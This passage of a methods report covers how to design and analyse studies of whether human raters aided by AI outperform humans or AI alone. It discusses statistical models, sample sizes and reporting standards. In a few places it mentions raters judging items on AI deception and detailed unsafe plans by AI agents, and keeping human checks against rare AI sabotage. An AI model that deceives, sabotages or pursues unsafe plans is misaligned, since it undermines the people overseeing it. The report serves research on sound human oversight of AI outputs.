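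Disagreements about facts can sometimes be resolved if the experts read each other's reasons and vote again, or if someone looks for evidence that the panel didn't have. If the experts still disagree, no accuracy figure can show whether the team or the AI was right.

On questions of value, such as whether a joke is too cruel, researchers can choose a group of people and ask what most of them would say after thinking about it. They can then test whether raters with AI help predict that answer better than the raters or the AI alone. This is a legitimate complementarity study, but it measures only how well the team predicts the group's answer. Choosing a different group could reverse the result, and high accuracy wouldn't establish that the group's view should guide the model.

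### Raters and items are both samples

A developer wants to know how a procedure will work with raters and items outside the study, so the analysis has to treat the study's raters and items as samples. Suppose ten raters judge the same 100 items and are right 75% of the time. Treating the 1,000 ratings as independent gives a margin of error of 2.7 points. But if item difficulty varies with a standard deviation of 25 points and rater skill with one of 8 points, the true margin is about seven points. Collecting ten more ratings of every item from similar raters would help only a little, because there would still be only 100 items.

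A mixed-effects logistic model deals with this by estimating how much raters and items vary. A simple version is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × help + u + v,

where p is the chance that a particular rater is right about a particular item. The variable "help" is 1 with AI help and 0 without it, u is higher for better raters, and v is higher for easier items. The model assumes that u and v each follow a normal distribution. In most studies, researchers should also let the effect of help vary between raters and between items. Otherwise, a form of help that benefits a few raters a lot could look reliably useful for everyone.

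The effect b is hard to interpret on its own. If b is 0.5, a rater's chance of being right rises from 70% to 79%, but from 95% to only 97%. Researchers should therefore convert the estimate into an average gain in percentage points.

An AI that gives one answer per item doesn't fit well into this model, because there is only one of it. A simple alternative is to subtract the AI's accuracy from the team's average accuracy on each item, then average these differences across items. Researchers can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling both raters and items from the data and recalculating the average difference. This treats the AI as fixed, so the result applies only to the version tested.

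### How radiologists run such studies

Radiologists have a standard design for this problem, called a multi-reader multi-case study. Several readers each judge many cases with and without a new tool. Many such studies measure accuracy by AUROC, here the chance that a patient with the disease gets a higher suspicion score than one without it. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* sets out the usual model, named after Obuchowski and Rockette:

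AUROC of reader j in condition i = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall average, τ is the effect of the condition, R is the reader's skill, and τR is how much more or less than average that reader benefits from the condition. The remaining errors ε are correlated because all the readers judge the same cases. For example, if the sample happens to include many easy scans, every reader's score will be too high. The program uses this model to calculate how many readers and cases a study needs.

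Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025) provide a good example in *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*. They recruited 61 readers from 17 countries and used scans from 360 men, 122 of whom had clinically significant cancer. They split the study into six parts, each with 60 scans and 8 to 11 readers, so nobody had to read all 360 scans. They balanced the parts by hospital, cancer rate and readers' experience.

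Each reader judged half of their 60 scans with AI help and half without it, in alternating blocks. After a four-week break, they judged all 60 again in a new order with the conditions swapped. The AI scored every scan from 1 to 10, on a scale the researchers had set using 420 other scans. The researchers chose the number of readers and the analysis before the study began.

With AI help, the readers' average AUROC rose from 0.882 to 0.916 (95% interval for the gain, 0.018 to 0.049). They caught 96.8% of the cancers instead of 94.3%, and cleared 50.1% of the men without cancer instead of 46.7%. Non-expert readers gained about three times as much AUROC as experts.

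The AI alone scored 0.947, so this well-run study found clear augmentation but no complementarity. Its main statistical test compared readers with and without AI, so it doesn't give an interval for the AI's lead over the assisted readers. A complementarity study should plan the comparison between assisted readers and the AI alone in advance, and recruit enough readers and cases for it.

Because the same readers judged the same scans twice, Twilt and colleagues could also count how often a reader's score changed. It changed in 33% of the 3,660 pairs of readings. Some of these changes would have happened without AI, since people are not perfectly consistent. Researchers could estimate how many by having readers score some scans twice without AI.

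A smaller study, *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, had a different result. Its six readers judged scans from 100 patients, and their AUROC was 0.87 with a commercial AI and 0.86 without it (p = 0.734). The two studies used different AIs, so both results may be right. But only about 26 of the patients in the smaller study had significant cancer, so it could easily have missed a gain of three points.

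### Votes, thresholds and multiple comparisons

When researchers combine several ratings by majority vote, every item should have the same number of ratings in every condition. If raters are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority of three is right 78.4% of the time and a majority of five 83.7%. A condition with five ratings per item would therefore appear about five points better than one with three, even if the AI help had no effect. If some items have extra ratings, researchers can randomly select the same number for each item and average the results over many selections.

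Researchers need held-out items to test their choice of prompts, displays and routing rules, as well as thresholds. If they try ten rules on the test items and report the best, the gain will be too high, even if each rule's threshold was set on separate data. All sentences from one conversation, or all questions about one story, should go into the same set so that the held-out items are new.

Studies with many displays also need a correction for multiple comparisons. Twilt and colleagues used the Holm–Bonferroni method for their three main outcomes. With this method, researchers sort the p-values and compare the smallest with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Two of the study's p-values were below 0.001 and the third was 0.01, so all three outcomes were significant. Twilt and colleagues treated all other analyses,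 including the comparison of experts with other readers, as exploratory and reported no p-values for them.

The breast ultrasound study had no such rule. Kwon and colleagues reported p-values for seven measures for each of the six radiologists, or 42 tests. If the AI had no effect, about two of these would still be below 0.05 by chance. Some of the individual improvements are unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but a p-value of 0.03 for one radiologist is very weak evidence.

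### How many items are needed?

Detecting a small gain takes a large study. Suppose researchers compare two protocols, such as an AI alone and the same AI with routing, by applying both to every item. Only items that exactly one protocol gets right help show which is better. Let d be the share of these items, and g the difference in accuracy between the protocols. Each item contributes +1, 0 or −1 to the comparison, with a variance of about d, so the standard error of the estimated g over n items is about √(d/n).

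For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, the gain must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). Solving for n gives

n ≈ 7.84 × d / g².

In the nine-source study by Xu and colleagues, routing gained 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. If exactly one of these two protocols is right on 2% of items, detecting a gain of that size takes 7.84 × 0.02 / 0.004², or about 9,800 items. Only routing would be right on about 118 of these items, and only the AI on about 78.

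| Items on which exactly one protocol is right | Gain | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 points | 9,800 |
| 2% | 1 point | 1,570 |
| 10% | 1 point | 7,840 |
| 10% | 2 points | 1,960 |
| 20% | 5 points | 630 |

Testing both protocols on the same items greatly reduces the number of items needed. If each protocol had its own items and was right about 70% of the time, detecting a gain of 0.4 percentage points would take over 200,000 items per protocol.

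The study also needs human work on only some of the 9,800 items. If the router sends 10% of them to people, they rate only 980. For yes-or-no questions, researchers can measure the gain with reference labels for only the items on which the two protocols disagree, about 196, because on every other item both are right or both are wrong. To estimate overall accuracy, they would also need labels for a random sample of the other items.

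The disputed items are likely to be difficult, however, so their labels may contain more mistakes than usual. If 10% of those labels are wrong at random, the measured gain shrinks from 0.4 to 0.32 points, and the study needs about 15,300 items.

The formula also treats the raters as fixed. If the benefit of AI help varies between raters with a standard deviation of four points, a study with 16 raters has a standard error of at least one point, however many items they judge. Such a study could reliably detect only gains of about three points or more. Before collecting data, researchers can simulate the study with plausible numbers of raters and items to see whether they need more raters or more items.

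### What do participants need to know?

A study can't show that people used an AI badly if they had no way of knowing how to use it well. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) argues that researchers can call people's decisions biased only if a perfectly rational participant could have found the best decision from the information provided. That participant would need to know the possible answers, how each is scored, and enough about how the AI's output relates to the truth to work out the probabilities.

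In one example from Hullman and colleagues, people use an AI's delay predictions to help them decide whether to book flights. The experimenters tell them that the AI is right 80% of the time and show its confidence, but don't say how common delays are or exactly what the confidence means. People who also see explanations follow more of the AI's wrong advice, and the experimenters conclude that explanations cause over-reliance. Hullman and colleagues object that nobody in the experiment could have worked out when to follow the AI. One remedy is to tell people how likely the AI is to be right given both the flight and the AI's prediction.

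The scoring also has to match the pay. In another version, a person who books a flight gains 50 cents if it is on time and loses a dollar if it is delayed. A person who doesn't book loses 50 cents if the flight is on time and gains 80 cents if it is delayed. With these payoffs, people should refuse any flight with more than about a 36% chance of delay. If a well-calibrated AI is 60% confident that a flight will be on time, the chance of delay is 40%, so the best choice is not to book. Researchers who analysed only accuracy would count that choice as under-reliance whenever the flight turned out to be on time.

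Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Their framework applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and only seven used the same scoring to pay participants and to analyse the results.

Some studies gave information about the AI's accuracy, but it didn't match the items people saw. Similarly, before the aneurysm study began, the researchers showed readers five correct AI findings to build trust. If the readers then accepted false findings, they were partly responding sensibly to a misleading sample. A general warning that the AI makes mistakes isn't enough either, because raters still don't know how many to expect.

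The critique conflicts with a common practice in radiology, which is not to tell readers how prevalent the disease is among the test cases. Readers who don't know this rate can't tell how suspicious a scan must be to warrant action. For this reason, Kwon and colleagues told their radiologists that about half the lesions were cancerous. Withholding the rate matters less for AUROC, which measures how well readers rank the cases and doesn't depend on a threshold. Researchers making claims about over-reliance or missed cases should tell raters the rate or let them learn it through practice.

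Hullman and colleagues argue for telling participants how accurate the AI is and how common errors are, even though real raters often don't know. They argue that vague instructions don't make an experiment more realistic, because they don't reproduce the goals and beliefs people have at work. Participants will instead guess what the researchers want, and different people will guess differently. Researchers who want to know how people behave under real uncertainty can still describe that behaviour, but shouldn't call it a mistake.

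The critique does not undermine comparisons of accuracy. If researchers assign conditions at random and the team scores higher than both the people alone and the AI alone, the team was more accurate in that experiment, whatever the participants knew. But the critique casts doubt on explanations of why a team falls short, because the raters may have judged badly or may have lacked the information to judge well.

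A rater might have the wrong idea of how common bad outputs are, misread the screen, change their mind too little after seeing the AI's answer, or know the probabilities and still choose badly. Hullman and colleagues suggest asking people for probabilities as well as decisions, which helps to tell these problems apart provided that honest answers earn the most. One way to ensure this is to reduce pay in proportion to the squared error of the stated probability. A rater who is 70% sure that an output is accurate then expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for claiming to be certain.

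## How can a study procedure carry over to new tasks, raters and models?

A procedure carries over if people can repeat its steps on a new task and get a trustworthy answer, even if the answer is different. For a finding to carry over, the same form of help or routing rule must work as well elsewhere. A developer who changes models every few months may have to settle for a procedure that carries over.

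### Why a procedure may outlast its findings

Findings about complementarity have carried over poorly so far. In the fact-checking study, evidence helped new raters but not experienced ones, and routing gained much less in the nine-source study. Another example comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), for which Shi, Christ and colleagues collected human and AI answers to 3,957 items from eight datasets, on subjects such as deception, bias and unsafe actions by AI agents.

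In the nine-source study, showing raters the AI's two most likely answers did no apparent harm when the AI was wrong. The eight-dataset study used a similar display with three answers. On items that Anthropic's Sonnet got wrong, the vote of three raters was right 36.7% of the time without the suggestions and 20.6% with them. The studies also differed in their models, tasks and choice of items, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Shi and colleagues add that their comparison doesn't establish cause.

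The procedure carried over better than the results. All three studies scored people and the AI on the same items, tested routing and compared forms of help, and each produced an answer its developer could use. But Rishub Jain led all three, so it is less clear how easily an unrelated team could repeat the work.

### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates how much a measurement would change with different raters, items or occasions. Researchers first run a generalizability (G) study to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each source and from combinations of sources. They then use these estimates in a decision (D) study to predict how precise other designs would be.

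*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applied generalizability theory to a Chinese exam. Thirty students each wrote two stories and two emails, and two trained human raters and seven AI models scored all 120 texts. The human scores were more reliable overall, though the AI models were reasonably consistent on stories. Combining human and AI scores improved reliability. Reliability here means that new raters and tasks would rank the students similarly, not that the scores are right. Two raters are also very few for estimating how much human raters differ.

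The same reasoning applies to the gain from AI help. If raters, items and occasions vary independently, the variance of the measured gain is roughly

σ²(raters)/R + σ²(items)/I + σ²(occasions)/O + σ²(rest)/N,

where R, I and O are the numbers of raters, items and occasions, and N is the number of comparisons between a judgement with help and one without.

Suppose the gain varies with a standard deviation of 5 points between raters, 20 between items and 2 between weeks, and the remaining noise is 60 points per comparison. Each rater contributes 40 comparisons.

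| Design | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 100 raters, 400 items, one week | 4.9 points |
| 200 raters, 400 items, one week | 4.6 points |
| 100 raters, 800 items, one week | 4.7 points |
| 100 raters, 400 items, spread over four weeks | 3.5 points |

In this invented case, spreading the same work over four weeks helps more than doubling the raters or the items does. A one-week study can't measure how results vary between weeks, so it would report a misleadingly small margin of about 2.9 points.

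The wording of the question and the design of the screen can also cause results to vary. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) uses the theory to separate the stable part of a model's preferences from the part that depends on how they are measured, and to estimate how many different measuring instruments researchers need for a reliable claim. A developer could likewise test a form of help on several screen designs before claiming it works in general.

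*Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) notes that earlier research on writing tests found dependability to be a property of the design and the population, not of the instrument alone. A rating screen that gave consistent results with one group of raters may therefore give inconsistent results with another. The theory also assumes that the conditions in a study are a fair sample of the conditions that researchers care about. That is plausible for next week's crowd workers, but next year's AI is not a random draw from this year's models. The developer has to measure how it behaves, because this can't be calculated from existing data.

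### Integrative experiment design

Researchers usually vary one or two things in an experiment and hold everything else constant. In *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) argue that the results of such experiments are hard to combine, because each team fixes the other conditions differently and nobody records how much the conditions differ between experiments. Their example is a century of conflicting research on whether groups outperform individuals, a question much like the one researchers ask about human-AI teams.

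Integrative experiment design is a proposed method in which researchers list every feature of the task, setting and participants that might matter, so that each possible experiment is a point in a "design space". They run experiments at points spread across the space, fit a model to the results and test its predictions on new points. Eight features with two values each give 256 possible experiments, and 20 give over a million, so researchers usually have to sample. They can do this at random, or use the model to pick the experiments likely to be most informative.

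*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) reports a large example. In these games, players put money into a shared fund, which grows and is then split equally among everyone. The researchers studied when letting players pay to punish each other increases a group's earnings. They varied 14 features, including group size, game length and whether players could chat, and ran 320 conditions once each. They then tested their predictions on 40 new conditions, with several games in each. In total, 7,100 people took part.

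In the new games, punishment raised a measure of group earnings by 29% in some settings and lowered it by 44% in others. The best statistical model explained 53% of the variation in results, while the average forecast of 53 academics explained 2%. None of the 553 people who made forecasts did better than the model. However, there were only 20 pairs of new conditions, and the margin of error for the model's lead over the academics just includes zero. The design also revealed combined effects that separate experiments could easily miss. For example, longer games made punishment more effective only if players could chat.

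A design space for rating might include the number of possible answers, how much better the AI performs than people, how much their errors overlap, the form of help, the raters' experience and whether they get feedback. The ten displays in the fact-checking study varied only the form of help.

Almaatouq and colleagues answer the objection that integrative experiments cost too much by arguing that separate papers cost more. They say a typical paper costs about $100,000 in labour and $1,000 in data collection, so a field that explores 100 points one paper at a time spends tens of millions of dollars. They estimate that one integrative experiment could cover the same points for about $2 million, even if it needed ten times as much data.

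That estimate is too optimistic for rating studies, where data cost much more. Jain and colleagues recruited for 800 hours of rating in each of the four experiments in their later wave. At $20 an hour, that would be $16,000 per experiment, not counting pay for the experts who supply reference labels. An integrative study would need far fewer ratings at each point but would still exceed most teams' budgets.

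Such a map could also go out of date. People will probably play public goods games in much the same way in two years, but the AI in a rating study will have changed. Researchers could reduce this problem by describing each AI in terms of its accuracy, calibration and error overlap instead of its name. They could then use the same measures to place a new model on the map and check whether the map predicts its results. A team that doesn't have the resources to build a map could still vary the two or three features most likely to change in its own work.

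### Human learning as a research aim

Most participants in complementarity experiments are new to the AI they work with. Berger and colleagues argue that this makes human-AI teams look worse than they could be, and that researchers should study how people learn to work with AI. Other research suggests that people handle probabilities better when they learn them from experience than when they read about them. Raters who find out which answers were right could therefore learn when to trust the AI over their own judgment.

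The evidence comes mainly from a reanalysis of the 2024 meta-analysis. When people saw explanations but got no feedback, human-AI teams did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was +0.30, although its interval runs from −0.18 to +0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. The researchers conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn how reliable the AI is.

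In three experiments for which every judgement was published in order, people learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals about it.

This makes learning worth testing, but without random assignment it doesn't establish that feedback produces complementarity. In one of the ten papers with feedback, Bansal and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Berger and colleagues adjusted for other differences between studies one at a time, and the direction of the results didn't change. That is reassuring, but it can't rule out the combined effect of several differences.

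Learning may also improve the combined system by making people more accurate on their own, even if they get no better at using the AI. This is why routing in the fact-checking study produced larger gains with practised raters.

Researchers could test both possibilities by randomly giving half of the raters feedback on practice items, then testing everyone without feedback, with and without AI help. They should then replace the AI with a newer model and test again. The participants in Bowman and colleagues' study learned not to trust a chatbot's arithmetic, and that lesson would hurt their performance if the next chatbot could do arithmetic.

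### A procedure that can be rerun

Each step below comes from published work. The combination is a suggestion made here, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Check a small sample. Shi and colleagues screened possible datasets on 100 to 200 items each. They required labels that were at least 90% accurate and a test model that scored below 70%. A developer with a fixed task can't choose an easier one for complementarity, but the sample shows early on how much room there is.

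2. Score people alone and the AI alone on the same items. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analyses depend on this comparison, and Bowman and colleagues show why the AI needs its best setup.

3. Count the items that both get right, only one gets right and neither gets right. Shi and colleagues call the share that only people get right the opportunity, and the share that only the AI gets right the risk. Perfect choices would improve on the better of the two by whichever share is smaller. In their study, the opportunity with Sonnet was 12.7% and the risk 15.5%, so the ceiling was 12.7 points above Sonnet's 65.3%.

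4. Fit the routing rule on separate items. Xu and colleagues used 40% of their questions for this. Shi and colleagues also kept two whole datasets out of the fitting, which tests whether a rule works on an unfamiliar task.

5. Test forms of help on the items that the router sends to people, as Jain and colleagues and Xu and colleagues did. Include a group without help and report accuracy separately for the AI's right and wrong answers.

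6. Confirm the best combination once on held-out items. Alsobay and colleagues registered their new conditions and sample sizes before they collected the data for this step.

7. Rerun the affected steps when something changes. Jain and colleagues recommend adapting help continuously as raters improve.

Step 5 reports results separately because an average can hide a serious loss. In the eight-dataset study, raters who worked through subtasks with AI answers were more accurate overall than unaided raters (64.5% against 62.5%), but less accurate on items that Google's Gemini got wrong (21.8% against 36.2%). Without help, raters recognized 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans by AI agents, compared with 84.9% with subtasks and 81.2% with suggested answers. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy might have adopted the subtasks, causing raters to miss a larger share of these unsafe plans.

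A rerun doesn't have to repeat everything:

| What changed | What to measure again | What to reuse |
|---|---|---|
| The AI rater | The AI's answers, the joint errors, routing and help | Items, labels and unaided human ratings |
| The raters | Human ratings with and without help, the joint errors and routing | Items, labels and the AI's answers |
| The model whose outputs people rate | Everything, on its new outputs | Instructions and software |
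| The task | Everything, starting with a pilot of the instructions | Software and analysis plan |

When only the AI rater changes, the developer can complete the first three steps and find out whether people still have anything to add without collecting new human ratings. But if the developer keeps choosing designs on the same held-out items, those items stop being a fair test, so each rerun needs some new ones.

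*AutoAnalysis* is a useful example of record-keeping. Vaccaro and colleagues registered their criteria and main analyses before running it. The software repeats the search on a schedule, and their published figures refer to a dated release of the data. A rating team could do the same, so that any change in its results comes from the model or rater pool rather than the analysis.

### When to stop

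Suppose a developer replaces the AI in the report's first invented example with a better one. The person is still right on 750 of 1,000 items, and the person and the AI still disagree on 240.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 730 | 20 | 750 |
| Human wrong | 220 | 30 | 250 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The ceiling is now 97%, only two points above the AI's accuracy. Always siding with the AI resolves 220 of the 240 disagreements correctly, so a team must resolve more than about 92% of them correctly to do better. With the old AI, the threshold was 71%. Even a team that resolved 95% correctly, which would take exceptionally good judgment about when to trust the AI, would get only eight more answers right per 1,000 items than the AI alone.

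It is sensible to stop looking for complementarity when even the ceiling would be too small a gain to justify the human work. The developer should set the smallest worthwhile gain before seeing the table and allow for sampling error. With 20 such items out of 1,000, the true opportunity could be between about 1.3% and 3.1%. If the smallest worthwhile gain is five points, the developer can stop. If it is one point, a team would have to capture about half of the opportunity, but routing in the nine-source study captured less than a twentieth.

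A large opportunity doesn't guarantee success either. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-AI pairing. Even when they used the test results to choose the best routing rule for each combination, the combinations scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the human and the AI alone. A developer who gets a result like this on the items used for fitting should not pay for a large confirmation study, but should keep the ratings in case a better router appears.

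There is also a theoretical case for stopping. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who receive information that overlaps with the AI's. When the overlap is high, people use the AI's advice so badly that the best option is always either the person alone or the AI alone. This result comes from a model of behaviour, but it fits settings where the rater and the AI read the same text and search the same web.

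Before stopping, the developer should check whether the 20 items have something in common. Suppose 15 of them are among 50 sentences about local events, and the AI alone is right on five of those 50. Sending all 50 to people would gain a net ten correct answers for 50 ratings, which may be worthwhile. The developer should confirm any such pattern on new items, because people can find something in common among almost any 20 sentences.

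The labels have to become more accurate as the AI does. Labels that are 90% accurate may be good enough for studying an AI that is 65% accurate, but useless for deciding whether to stop when the AI is 95% accurate.

Stopping means people no longer rate ordinary items to raise average accuracy. A developer worried about rare sabotage may still keep human checks.

### Shared datasets and reporting standards

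Few studies publish enough information for anyone to apply such a rule, since most don't score the AI alone. Berger and colleagues ask researchers to report standard performance measures even when these aren't the main outcome, and to share every participant's judgements.

The most useful addition to a rating study would be the four counts in the table above, reported for each task. They fit on one line, and readers can use them to calculate both accuracies, the ceiling and the share of disagreements a team must get right. Researchers should also report the AI's exact version and prompt, the raters' experience, the order of their judgements and the source of the labels.

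Shared datasets make studies easier to compare and save each team the cost of expert labels. But a public dataset can end up in the next model's training data, which would make that model look better than it is on new items. So developers also need some private items.

The results also depend on which datasets researchers choose. Shi and colleagues left out tasks on which a model was already very accurate. This is reasonable for developing methods, but it means that their 12.7% opportunity probably overstates what a developer would find in ordinary rating work. As models improve, people will be able to contribute on fewer of these tasks, and researchers will have to replace the others.

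### Can simulated raters replace people in early rounds?

Simulated participants could make the early rounds of a study cheaper. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a tool for improving behavioural studies with simulations. When an AI critic flags a topic that the study's questions don't cover, another component drafts one in the same style and shows it to the study's owner. This kind of help carries little risk because a person can reject a bad question.

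Simulated raters can also test the software, expose some confusing instructions and rule out weak designs, as they did for the DxHF interface. They are much less suitable for estimating the opportunity, which depends on people making different mistakes from the AI. In the eight-dataset study, the correlation between errors was 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 for people and a model. On the held-out items, the ceiling was 74.9% for the two models and 78.1% to 79.1% for a model paired with people. A developer who used a second model in place of people could therefore underestimate the ceiling and stop too early.

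The task for those models was to answer correctly, and a model instructed to imitate crowd workers might make mistakes more like theirs. A developer can test this with data from an earlier round by checking whether the simulated raters are wrong on the same items as the real ones and respond to each form of help in the same way. Even a good match would need checking again after a change of task or raters, so each new round still needs at least a small group of people.
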